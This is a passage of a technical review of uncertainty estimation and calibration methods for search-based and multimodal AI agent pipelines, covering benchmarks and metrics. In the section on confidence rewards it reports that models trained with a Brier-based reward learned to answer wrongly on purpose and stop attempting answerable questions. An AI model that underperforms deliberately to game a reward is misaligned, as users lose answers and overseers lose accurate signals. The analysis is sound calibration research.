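- It has the model check whether the retrieved documents support the final answer and whether the answer addresses the question. If the answer fails the check, the agent starts searching again.

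The first two changes occur at a random point in the original run, and the third always comes at the end. The agent then continues as usual from the changed step. Confidence is the share of the B new runs that give the original answer r:

```
confidence = (number of new runs that answer r) / B
```

In the Death Valley question, Chameleon's query found a page about tourism. A rewritten query might find a page about the desert's many species. If six of ten altered runs then chose the other option, confidence in the original answer would be 0.40. Unlike ordinary self-consistency, R2C can fall below 0.50 on a two-option question, because it measures support for the original answer even when the other answer is more common.

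Soudani and colleagues tested R2C on five search agents and three sets of text-only questions, with Qwen2.5-7B as the language model. The table shows average AUROC for four methods that rerun all or part of the search and count matching answers.

| What changes between runs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Only the final answer, with the same documents | 0.706 |
| Everything, starting again from the question | 0.743 |
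| Everything after a random point in the original run | 0.765 |
| A deliberate change at a random point, then everything after it (R2C) | 0.820 |

Resampling only the final answer gave the least useful confidence, as expected when every sample depends on the same evidence. R2C also retrieved more varied evidence, with about 25 different documents per question, compared with about 15 for restarting from the question and 6 for resampling only the answer.

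R2C needed fewer runs because it made each one more informative. With three runs and about 700 tokens, it reached an AUROC of about 0.77, roughly what the other methods achieved with ten runs and 1,700 tokens. It doesn't need token probabilities. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 0.835, compared with 0.742 for the next best method.

The score also helped agents decide when to decline a question. With R2C, their decisions to answer or decline were right 80.3% of the time on average, compared with 75.4% for the next best method. But Soudani and colleagues didn't measure calibration. Telling a model that good evidence is misleading may lead it to abandon a correct answer, which would make the score too low.

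### Passing on other possible answers

A confidence score indicates to a later module that an answer is doubtful, but not which other answers are plausible. In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pass on the alternatives too. Their method develops their earlier proposal for reducing confidence laundering, the loss of information about uncertainty when a module passes on only its chosen answer.

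The first module passes on a list of possible answers. Each has a weight, which is the probability the module gives it, and a compact summary of the model's internal state for that answer, 64 numbers long. When new evidence arrives, small trained networks update the weights. In the version for several candidates, the update is

```
mixed(i)  = (1 − α) × inherited weight(i) + α × weight from new evidence(i)
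weight(i) ∝ mixed(i) × exp( ρ(i) )
```

The networks set α, which controls how much new evidence replaces the inherited weights, and ρ, a correction for each answer. The symbol ∝ means that LProp rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The final uncertainty is 1 minus the weight of the leading answer.

Suppose an agent first gives "few species live in Death Valley" a weight of 0.7 and "many species" a weight of 0.3. Based on a new page alone, it would give them weights of 0.2 and 0.8. With α at 0.5, the mixed weights are 0.45 and 0.55. A correction of 0.5 in favour of "many species" changes them to 0.33 and 0.67, so the agent switches its answer and reports an uncertainty of 0.33.

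LProp can recover only answers already on its list. For open-ended questions, the first module samples four answers, and an "other" category holds the probability that none of them is right. That category can raise the reported uncertainty, but LProp can't select it as an answer.

Shi and colleagues tested LProp with two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, on four sets of text-only questions. They gave the first module part of the evidence and revealed the rest in stages. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, it scored 0.747, against 0.653 for UProp and 0.648 for SAUP. It used 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average, and it also improved the answers. On BoolQ, for example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 83.1% with LProp and 78.7% with the best alternative.

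LProp had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on hundreds or thousands of questions with known answers, while UProp and this version of SAUP were not. Shi and colleagues also ran controls in which the next module received only the probabilities or a short written summary. The full method corrected more wrong answers than either control, so the internal states probably contributed something.

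The same experiment casts doubt on SAUP's large gains on StrategyQA. With Qwen3-8B, SAUP scored only 0.507 there and UProp 0.462, no better than chance. Shi and colleagues used different models, replayed recorded searches and let the agent reconsider its answer at the end, so this isn't a direct replication. But it does show that SAUP's original scores, close to 0.8, don't carry over to every setup.

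Replaying the searches also kept the later evidence the same whatever the first module's output. This left out an important source of error, since in a pipeline that searches from a caption, a mistake in that output can lead to a poor query.

### Tool errors and model hesitation

The methods need different kinds of access, and some register a tool's mistake only if it makes the model hesitate.

| Method | Token probabilities | Repeated sampling | Labeled examples | Internal states | Tool errors that can affect the score directly |
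|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donaldson and colleagues' network | Yes | Several samples of some steps | No | No | None |
| PropUQ-MAS | Optional | No | No | No | None |
| SAUP | Yes | No | Only for learned weights | No | Results that don't match the query |
| UProp | Yes | Ten runs, ten samples per step | No | No | None |
| R2C | No | Three to ten extra runs | No | No | Errors that another search contradicts |
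| LProp | Yes | Four samples for open-ended questions | Yes | Yes | Errors that later evidence contradicts |

Suppose the search for Death Valley returns a page that falsely states that almost nothing lives there. The planner may write the same plan every time, the evaluator may rate the page as sufficient, and the generator may assign high confidence to its answer. The Bayesian network would then produce a high confidence estimate. SAUP's distances would probably be small, because the page fits the query well.

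UProp's formulas assume that the agent's decisions completely determine the search results, so only the decisions can add uncertainty. If the agent writes nearly the same query every time and gets the same false page, UProp would miss the error, and its uncertainty estimate would not rise.

R2C and LProp have a better chance of detecting a false claim because they can use conflicting evidence. A rewritten query or a later step might turn up an accurate page. Neither method helps if every search repeats the false claim, and LProp also needs the right answer to be on its list of candidates.

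R2C would have more trouble detecting a wrong caption than a wrong search result. Its three changes affect queries, reasoning and answers, but none produces a new caption, so every altered run would start from the same wrong caption. The method would need a fourth change, such as asking for a new caption or using a different captioner. Soudani and colleagues suggest vision-language models for future work.

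### A test with images

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) tests confidence estimates with both images and retrieved text, but with a single retrieval step rather than a chain. The questions are about a photograph and require encyclopedic knowledge, such as where the bird in the picture commonly lives. A vision-language model answers them using the picture and one retrieved passage.

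Binz and colleagues' method, LeMUQ, calculates the probability of each token in the answer four times: with the full input, without the image, without the passage, and without either. A small language model then takes the question, the passage, the answer and these probabilities as input, and predicts whether the answer is correct. They trained it on answers to 15,000 questions for each combination of model, question set and retrieval method.

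LeMUQ's average AUROC was 0.880, compared with 0.843 for a similar trained scorer that used only the probabilities from the full input and 0.752 for the best untrained method. The difference between the two trained scorers may not come only from removing inputs, because LeMUQ's scorer also receives the retrieved passage. Leaving out any one of the four sets of probabilities lowered the average AUROC by at most 0.007.

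The vision-language models answered only 13.7% of the questions correctly on average, so the test provides little evidence about pipelines that are usually right. LeMUQ's performance also depends on the model that supplied its training data. When Binz and colleagues trained it on answers from Qwen3-VL-4B and tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B, its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.72, lower than that of the simpler trained scorer in all six comparisons.

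For one of the two question sets, another model, GPT-5-mini, wrote a search query naming what was in the picture. If it misidentified a bird, the search would probably return a passage about the wrong one, much as a bad caption leads to a bad query. LeMUQ doesn't receive GPT-5-mini's uncertainty, so it could detect such a mistake only from its effects on the passage and the answer's probabilities.

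A pipeline with a captioner could use the same idea by recalculating the answer's probability without the caption. A large drop would show that the answer depends on the caption, but not whether the caption is right. Removing the incorrect caption "scissors" could sharply lower the probability of the wrong answer "hard", just as removing an accurate caption could lower the probability of a correct one.

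## Can pipelines be trained or recalibrated to report better confidence?

The easiest fix changes only the confidence the pipeline reports. An engineer runs the pipeline on questions with known answers, compares its reported confidence with its accuracy, and fits a function that maps the first to the second. If answers reported at 95% confidence are right 80% of the time, the function turns 95% into 80%.

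Temperature scaling, the best-known version, has one adjustable number, T:

```
new confidence = σ( ln( c / (1 − c) ) / T ),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Here c is the original confidence. A T above 1 pulls every confidence toward 50%. With T = 1.5, for example, 95% becomes 88% and 60% becomes 57%.

The rescaling function is monotone, so it keeps answers in the same order of confidence and AUROC doesn't change. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) gives an example with agents that answered text-only questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the agents' last-step token probabilities from 0.424 to 0.139. The small drop in AUROC, from 0.614 to 0.610, probably comes from fitting a separate temperature to each part of the data.

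Rescaling can't correct confidence for bad evidence if the original confidence doesn't reflect it. In the earlier example of a pipeline that writes its search query from the caption, the solution generator always reported 95% confidence and was right 84% of the time. Rescaling would change every 95% to 84% and reduce ECE to zero. But the pipeline is right only 30% of the time when both the caption and the search result are bad, so 84% is still 54 points too high in those cases, and it is 11 points too low when both are good.

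Temperature scaling also can't bring a confidence that started above 50% down to 50% or lower, however large T is. This matters on hard questions such as those in HLE, an expert-level exam, where Zhang and colleagues' rescaled confidence still had an ECE of 0.436. The Brier scores imply that the agents succeeded on roughly one question in ten, so a confidence stuck just above 50% would produce an ECE of about that size. Platt scaling avoids the problem by adding a constant inside σ, which can lower confidence to any level.

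### Rewarding accurate confidence

To rank right answers above wrong ones more reliably, a pipeline needs new information or a model that uses its information better. In a pilot study, Xuan and colleagues found that search raised a small model's confidence in its wrong answers, and they tried to train models to use their information better. They used three open text-only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, which searched a copy of Wikipedia and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

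Xuan and colleagues' training method samples several attempts at each question, gives each attempt a reward, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how accurate the model's stated confidence is. They compared two replacements for this reward. In both, q is the stated confidence, between 0 and 1.

```
Brier-based reward:       right:  1 − λ(1 − q)²
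                          wrong:  −λq²

Margin-separated reward:  right:  1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
                          wrong:  −β₂q²
```

The table gives the rewards when λ, β₁ and β₂ are all 1.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Brier-based reward | Margin-separated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.99 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.36 | 1.36 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.81 |

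Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries and states 90% confidence, its Brier-based reward averages 0.2 × 0.99 − 0.8 × 0.81 = −0.45. If it tries and honestly states 20%, the average is 0.04. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0%, the reward is 0, which is much better than the overconfident attempt and almost as good as the honest one. A model that hasn't yet learned to lower its confidence when it tries may therefore learn to answer wrongly on purpose.

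Under the margin-separated reward, a model loses more reward by giving up. An honest attempt at the same question now averages 0.24, while a deliberate failure still earns 0. A right answer earns at least 1, even at 0% confidence, and a wrong answer earns at most 0. Under the Brier-based reward with λ = 1, right and wrong answers both earn 0 if the model states 0%.

In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied which rewards encourage a model to fail on purpose. When the Brier penalty has weight λ = 1, a model that reports its true probability p of being right receives an average reward of p². This rises with p and is never worse than the zero it would get by failing on purpose. The reward is therefore safe in theory, and any loss of accuracy under it comes from the training process. A larger λ isn't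 safe even in theory. With λ = 2, the average reward for honest reporting is 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by failing on purpose.

When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the margin-separated reward is exactly twice the Brier-based reward with λ = ½. Doubling every reward changes little, because the training method compares attempts with each other, so the main difference between the two rewards is how much weight they give correctness relative to confidence. If β₁ and β₂ differ, a model no longer maximises its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. For example, when β₂ is twice β₁, a model with a 50% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating 33%.

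### What the rewards achieved

The training data did not include SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions. These results are for Qwen2.5-3B, the smallest model, searching the Wikipedia copy.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search only, no confidence reward | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.587 | 0.702 |
| Same model, rescaled with T = 1.5 | 34.8% | 0.583 | 0.549 | 0.702 |
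| Brier-based reward, λ = 1 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Brier-based reward, λ = ⅓ | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Margin-separated reward | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.191 | 0.763 |

With λ = 1, the confidence scores look almost perfect, but the model lost more than a third of its right answers. It probably stated only 0% or 100% confidence, giving 100% to every right answer and a few wrong ones, and 0% to everything else. This pattern matches the numbers in that row and reproduces the model's scores on NQ and HotpotQA to three decimal places. On SimpleQA-verified, it would mean that about 76% of the answers had 0% confidence and were all wrong. Real attempts would sometimes succeed, so the model seems to have stopped trying to answer many questions it could have answered. The two other models also lost accuracy on this set, falling from 40.7% to 24.4% and from 42.2% to 33.1%.

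The margin-separated reward maintained accuracy and raised AUROC from 0.702 to 0.763, which no monotone rescaling could do. Its advantage in ECE is less impressive because the rescaled version in the table is a weak baseline. Xuan and colleagues set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it, and no temperature could have brought confidence near 35%. A function that assigned 35% confidence to every answer would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.227.

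That constant is a useful standard for the trained models too. On SimpleQA-verified, all three models trained with the margin-separated reward had better Brier scores than if they had always stated their own accuracy. On NQ and HotpotQA, the question sets used in training, all three had worse scores than the constant would have given. Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, scored 0.303 on NQ, compared with 0.248 for the constant. The models were still badly calibrated on those two sets, so it would make sense to rescale their confidence after training.

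Xuan and colleagues then replaced the Wikipedia copy with live web search, without further training. Each cell shows the result without the confidence reward, then the result with the margin-separated reward.

| Model, live web search | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.2% → 76.2% | 0.213 → 0.175 | 0.659 → 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.3% → 71.0% | 0.204 → 0.176 | 0.831 → 0.790 |
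| Qwen3-4B | 85.3% → 85.0% | 0.140 → 0.034 | 0.825 → 0.765 |

All three models kept some improvement in ECE, but for Qwen2.5-3B, switching to live search had already lowered ECE by far more than the reward did. The reward made the other two models worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so the gain in AUROC did not transfer reliably.

The reward also improved calibration when the model used a code interpreter. On the MATH-500 problems, ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 with almost no change in accuracy. On the much harder AIME 2025 problems, it fell from 0.687 to 0.519, so the model remained extremely overconfident.

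ECE can also drop sharply because an agent learns how often success occurs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with four such rewards on ALFWorld, the simulated household described earlier. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. But the success rate attached to each step was only 5.7%, and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%. The paper attributes much of the improvement to the agent learning this base rate. Discrimination also improved somewhat, with AUROC in the first steps rising by 0.05 to 0.10.

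### Training confidence to follow the evidence

These rewards compare confidence only with the correctness of the answer. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, added a reward for lowering confidence when the evidence gets worse. They trained three vision-language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, some of them from ScienceQA. The models answered each question with the original image and with a damaged copy, and the training penalized them if confidence did not fall enough:

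```
penalty = max( 0,  c(damaged) − c(clean) + m + α·s )
```

Here s is the severity of the damage, and m and α set how large the drop in confidence must be. If m is 0.05, α is 0.2 and s is 0.4, confidence has to fall by 0.13. A model that outputs a confidence of 0.90 for the clean image and 0.85 for the damaged one gets a penalty of 0.08. A second penalty applies when a wrong attempt at a question has nearly as much confidence as a right attempt at the same question.

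The damaged-image penalty reduced expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score while accuracy stayed about the same. The ranking penalty mainly improved accuracy. Cui and colleagues argue that rescaling confidence scores later can't make them respond to the evidence in this way. That is correct when the original confidence is the same for good and bad images.

An engineer could train a captioning pipeline in the same way, with accurate captions in place of clean images and wrong captions in place of damaged ones. But while damage to an image is usually visible, a wrong caption can be as fluent as an accurate one, as with "a pair of scissors" and "a jump rope". The model could learn to tell them apart only where the question or another tool reveals the error. The penalty also applies whether or not the model still needs the evidence. If a model can answer from the text alone, as GPT-4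 often could on ScienceQA, its confidence need not fall much when the image is poor.

*RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer, and uses both in training.

### Calibrators that read the whole run

A separate program can also estimate confidence from the full record of an agent's steps, called a trajectory, without any change to the language model. Zhang and colleagues call their version Holistic Trajectory Calibration. They recorded the probability of every token the agent wrote and summarized each run in 48 numbers. These measure how confidence changes from one step to the next, how much it fluctuates within a step, the first and last steps in particular, and the structure of the run, such as the number of steps.

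A logistic model then multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability of success. Zhang and colleagues chose this simple model because labeled runs are expensive. When trained on 100 to 400 runs, it had lower and more stable errors than neural networks. A reduced version automatically drops most of the 48 numbers.

| Text-only questions | Last-step probability, rescaled: ECE | Last-step probability, rescaled: AUROC | Whole run, reduced version: ECE | Whole run, reduced version: AUROC |
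|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.068 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.102 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.436 | 0.628 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

On SimpleQA and GPQA, the earlier steps contained useful information that the last step lacked. The large improvement in ECE on HLE isn't evidence of this, because AUROC hardly changed. The logistic model's constant term lets it fit the low success rate, which temperature scaling can't do.

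Calibrators trained on one set of questions and applied to another show the same split between ranking and calibration. One trained on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, ranked runs on HLE as well as one trained on HLE itself, with an AUROC of 0.645. But it was far too confident, with an ECE of 0.504, compared with 0.031 for the calibrator trained on HLE. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in how agents reason on the two exams, but a lower success rate on HLE would also explain it. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier research on how a change in the success rate changes what a predicted probability means.

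Calibrators transferred better between similar tasks. One trained on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.070 on HotpotQA, slightly better than the 0.082 of a calibrator trained on HotpotQA itself. Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven question sets and applied it to GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. It had a better ECE than a calibrator trained on GAIA (0.118 versus 0.142) but a worse AUROC (0.647 versus 0.686).

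All 48 numbers come from the agent's own writing, so they may not reflect the error when the agent confidently accepts a false page. Adding the captioner's score or a second model's rating of the caption would give the calibrator evidence about the tools, though each addition requires more labeled runs. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) instead uses the model's internal representations. These could reveal some uncertainty that the token probabilities miss, but the method only works for models whose internals are accessible.

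In experiments by Lin and colleagues, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction handles uncertainty differently, by returning a set of possible answers and guaranteeing how often the set will contain the right one. CONFLARE uses it to set the similarity threshold for retrieved passages.

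Suppose an engineer wants a pipeline to answer multiple-choice questions with sets of options that include the correct one 90% of the time, and has 99 questions with known answers. The engineer scores each question as 1 minus the probability the pipeline gave the correct option, sorts the scores, and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold, because 90 is 90% of (99 + 1). If the threshold is 0.7, the pipeline keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3 on new questions. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for A, B and C would give the set {B, C}.

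The guarantee doesn't require the probabilities to be calibrated or even sensible. Poor probabilities make the sets larger. On a two-option question, the set may contain both options, which is always correct but useless. The guarantee also holds only on average over all questions. A pipeline's sets could include the right answer for 97% of questions without images and 80% of questions with them, and still meet the 90% target.

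### Extending the guarantee to several modules

Guarantees for separate modules don't carry over to the whole pipeline, and neither does calibrated confidence. If three modules each succeed on 90% of questions and fail independently, all three succeed on only 72.9% of questions.

Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules*, addressed this for systems with two modules and a number as output, where conformal prediction returns an interval. They wanted to use separate test data for each module, without examples that pass through the whole system. Their method splits the error of the final output into two parts:

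- U is how much the final output changes when the second module receives the first module's output instead of the correct input.
- W is how far the second module's output is from the truth when its input is correct.

The total error is never more than U + W. If U and W each stay below their own limits 95% of the time, the total stays below the sum of those limits at least 90% of the time, whether or not the two errors are related. For a captioning pipeline, U would measure how much an option's probability changes when a machine-written caption replaces a correct one.

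Gong and colleagues tested the method on Matterport3D, a collection of indoor photographs, with a target of 90%. The first module estimated the distance to everything in a photograph, and the second used those estimates to predict how much two views overlap.

| Method | Intervals that contained the truth | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrating only the second module | 27.5% | 0.33 |
| Examples of the whole system | 90.9% | 1.14 |
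| Separate module data, one limit for all cases | 99.6% | 1.50 |
| Separate module data, limits for groups of similar cases | 90.8% | 1.22 |

The first row shows the risk of calibrating only a solution generator. That version failed, even with a correction for the change in the second module's inputs, because a correct response to a wrong input is usually the wrong final answer. For example, "hard" is the right property for scissors, but it is the wrong answer when the picture shows a jump rope.

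The other rows are less encouraging than their hit rates suggest. An overlap ratio normally lies between 0 and 1, so answering "between 0 and 1" would be right every time, with a width of only 1. The grouped version had about ten examples per group, too few to guarantee a 90% hit rate, so its 90.8% is only an observed result.

*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) proposes a simpler method for longer pipelines when complete examples are available. The method scores each module on each example and keeps only the highest score. If the caption, search result and answer score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, the example's score is 0.6. Ordinary conformal prediction then sets one threshold for these maximum scores. If the highest score is below the threshold, all the others are too, so the guarantee covers every module at once without assuming that modules fail independently.

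Kotte tested PASC on a text-only pipeline that finds names in sentences, links each name to a database entry, and assigns it a type, such as person or place. With a 90% target, 96.4% of sentences counted as covered. The figure was 86.5% when each module had its own 90% target, and 93.4% when each module's target was raised to 96.7%.

However, these figures measure how often every module was confident enough in its own output, not how often the pipeline was right. The scores don't use the correct labels, so a sentence can count as covered even if every module was wrong. The breakdown of the results fits this reading, since coverage was 100% everywhere except in the fifth of sentences where the name finder was least confident. PASC also reached only 76.6% when the target was 80%.

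The maximum-score method would still work with scores based on correct labels, but someone would have to write a correct caption and judge the search results for every calibration question. The method is also stricter than most users need, because a pipeline can answer correctly despite a bad caption. An engineer who needs a guarantee only for the final answer can treat the whole pipeline as one module and use questions with known answers, as in the second row of Gong and colleagues' table. ScienceQA has thousands of these questions. Labels for each module are worth collecting mainly when a person or a later module will use the alternative captions or passages.

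### When the search engine or captioner changes

Rescaling, trajectory calibrators and conformal prediction all assume that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. For conformal prediction, the precise assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases together with the new case does not change their joint probability. Changing the search engine or captioner breaks this assumption, even if the users, questions and language model stay the same.

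The results for Qwen2.5-3B show how large the error can be. Before the confidence training, the model was about equally confident with the Wikipedia copy and with live search, although it was right more than twice as often with live search. An engineer who calibrated it on the Wikipedia copy would convert its average confidence of 96% to about 35%, which would be about 41 points too low after a switch to live search. If the engineer instead calibrated it on live search and switched to the Wikipedia copy, the converted confidence would be about 41 points too high. The engineer could not detect either switch from the model's stated confidence.

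A new captioner can also break a conformal guarantee without an obvious sign. Suppose an engineer sets the threshold with an accurate captioner, then installs a cheaper one that often mistakes ropes for scissors. The solution generator will more often give the correct option a probability below 0.3, so more than 10% of the sets will omit the correct answer. The sets may be as small as before, because the generator is just as confident about scissors as about ropes.

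Engineers can correct the confidence estimates of a changed pipeline by running it on labeled questions and recalibrating. With 100 questions, the standard error of a measured 90% hit rate is 3 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 1. Engineers can schedule recalibration when they replace a captioner themselves. But the ranking or index of a commercial search engine can change without notice, so a pipeline that depends on one needs regular recalibration with fresh labeled questions.

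## How should these confidence estimates be tested?

After recalibrating a pipeline, an engineer needs a separate set of labeled questions to check whether its confidence estimates have improved. Researchers have mainly used ScienceQA for pipelines that rely on search results and image captions.

### ScienceQA as a test

ScienceQA has several advantages as a test set. A question can come with a picture, a text passage, both (30.8% of questions) or neither (33.9%), so a pipeline has to handle different kinds of evidence. The multiple-choice answers are easy to score. Published results are available for both Chameleon and vPGM, and Huang and colleagues released tool outputs, so others can test a new confidence method on the same captions and search results.

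Most questions also come with a lecture giving general knowledge about the topic (83.9%) and an explanation of the particular answer (90.5%). An experimenter could use the lectures as clean evidence, but not the explanations, which nearly give the answer away. In *Learn to Explain*, GPT-3 scored 73.97% without either, 73.59% with the lecture and 94.13% with both.

Each pipeline produces its own captions and search results, so ScienceQA has no labels for their quality. A low expected calibration error (ECE) therefore can't show whether confidence was lower on questions with bad evidence.

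Many right answers on ScienceQA don't depend on the evidence. Random guessing scores about 40%, and GPT-4 scored 84% without tools or pictures. A small model trained for the ScienceQA paper on only the questions and options scored 54.44%, compared with 59.02% when it also had the pictures and text passages. If a pipeline would get a question right without a caption, a bad caption may do no harm, and high confidence may be justified.

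Some models may also have seen the questions in training. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of this by reordering the answer options. A model that has memorized the original order should do worse when the correct answer moves to another letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions and 2.4 points on its test questions. Most other models' accuracy changed little on the test questions.

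Song and colleagues checked the method by adding 1,340 test questions to a small model's training data. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to about 70%, then fell by 2 to 3 points when they reordered the options. Such a drop doesn't prove memorization, since a model may simply prefer certain letters. Training questions can also help a model on the test. ScienceQA's 21,208 questions include only 9,122 different question texts and were split at random, so the same wording can appear in both the training and test sets. When the researchers added 2,000 training questions instead of test questions, test accuracy rose by 2.9 points.

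ScienceQA also leaves little room for improvement. People recruited online scored 88.40%, and Llama3-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 86.54% on Huang and colleagues' subset with the four-variable version of vPGM. *Scientists' First Exam* (2025) reports that leading models do well on ScienceQA but poorly on its own 66 expert-written tasks, which use images from five sciences. A pipeline with 95% accuracy would get only about 210 of ScienceQA's 4,241 test questions wrong, which leaves few errors for a confidence estimate to detect.

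### Questions that need both images and search

MMSearch-Plus, the set of picture questions that Wu, Gao and Yang used to study search agents, avoids some of these problems. Its questions require web searches about a picture, and models could rarely answer them when Wu and colleagues replaced the pictures with blank images. Evidence from the picture therefore matters far more than it does on ScienceQA. *Sci-MMR* (2026) is closer to ScienceQA in subject, since it tests multimodal agents on multi-step scientific reasoning that relies on evidence.

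Testing an agent's confidence estimates requires knowing whether each answer was right and what confidence the agent reported, so the reported confidence must be saved with the record of the run. Binz and colleagues scored confidence on questions with both a picture and retrieved text, but each answer used only one retrieved passage. Lin and colleagues found no benchmark that releases agents' runs from several fields under a common procedure for comparing confidence estimates. Such a benchmark could score how well confidence predicts success from saved runs and their final outcomes, so it wouldn't need a label for every step.

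### Why one metric is not enough

One confidence estimate can have a better ECE than another but a worse AUROC. Lin and colleagues tested several estimates with Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld, the text-only simulated household. The model's stated probability of success, rescaled to match the actual success rate, had an ECE below 0.001 but an AUROC of 0.498, no better than chance. The product of the model's confidences in its steps so far had an ECE of 0.093 and an AUROC of 0.662.

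The rescaled estimate had almost no calibration error, but rescaling had made it almost constant, close to the average success rate of 11%, so it couldn't help anyone decide which runs to stop. The product was less accurate as a probability but more useful for that decision.

ECE can also change when only accuracy changes. Suppose a pipeline reports 80% confidence in every answer. Its ECE is zero on an easy set where it gets 80% right, but 0.20 on a harder set where it gets 60% right. A pipeline that always reports 60% would look better calibrated on the harder set. This is why ECE fell so far when Xuan and colleagues' small model switched to live web search, even though its average confidence barely moved.

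The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a fair baseline is again a constant confidence equal to the pipeline's own accuracy. If accuracy is a, this baseline has a Brier score of a(1 − a), which is 0.16 at 80% accuracy and 0.24 at 60%.

AUROC can also mislead, because it can be high when confidence separates easy questions from hard ones but can't tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which methods with good overall calibration often did poorly at making the second distinction. This matters when a pipeline has to choose between two answers, one based on a good caption and the other on a bad one.

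### Scoring confidence during a run

A confidence score for the final answer comes too late to prevent a bad search. Lin and colleagues therefore propose a version of ECE that scores confidence at several points in a run, which they call checkpoints. At each one, the agent estimates the chance that the whole run will succeed. The metric compares that estimate with the final outcome:

```
checkpoint ECE = sum over groups m of
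                 (n_m / n) × | success rate in m − average confidence in m |
```

Each group m contains n_m of the n checkpoints, all with similar confidence. If an agent gives a run a 90% chance of success at step 1 and 70% at step 4, and the run fails, the metric compares both numbers with zero.

The tests used two text-only tasks. In one, an agent answered 300 HotpotQA questions, taking up to six search or answer steps for each. In the other, agents carried out ALFWorld chores in up to 50 steps. The baseline was a simple model that predicted success from only the current step number and the record of other runs.

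| Task and model | Checkpoint ECE, stated confidence | Checkpoint ECE, step number | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

Stated confidence did not consistently rank runs better than the step number did. On HotpotQA, it was slightly better, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, it was clearly worse, and Llama's stated confidence tended to be higher in failed runs. On the HotpotQA questions, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence ranked runs significantly better than the step number did, though it was badly overconfident, with a checkpoint ECE of 0.248.

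Comparing ECE favours the step-number model, because it was trained on labelled runs while the agents' stated confidence was not adjusted in this way. Rescaling the stated confidence removes this advantage but doesn't fix the ranking. For Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, rescaling lowered checkpoint ECE to 0.008, but AUROC was still only 0.549.

The step number helps predict whether a run will succeed, because long runs often fail. On HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77.1% of three-step runs but only 13.3% of those that reached the six-step limit. The agents didn't lower their confidence enough as runs got longer. The next table shows stated confidence minus the success rate, so a positive number means overconfidence.

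| Task and model | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models became more overconfident at later steps, although Gemini's figure for the late steps comes from only 13 checkpoints. Pooling the checkpoints from all steps hid this change. Qwen2.5-32B had a pooled error of 0.125, but it was underconfident by 0.166 at step 1 and overconfident by 0.320 at step 6. Rescaling all the checkpoints together lowered the pooled error to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

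A tester should therefore report the signed gap at each stage. Reporting only the largest stage ECE can mislead, because ECE tends to be higher in small groups. In a simulation with the HotpotQA checkpoints, the largest ECE was typically 2.2 times the pooled ECE even for a perfectly calibrated estimate.

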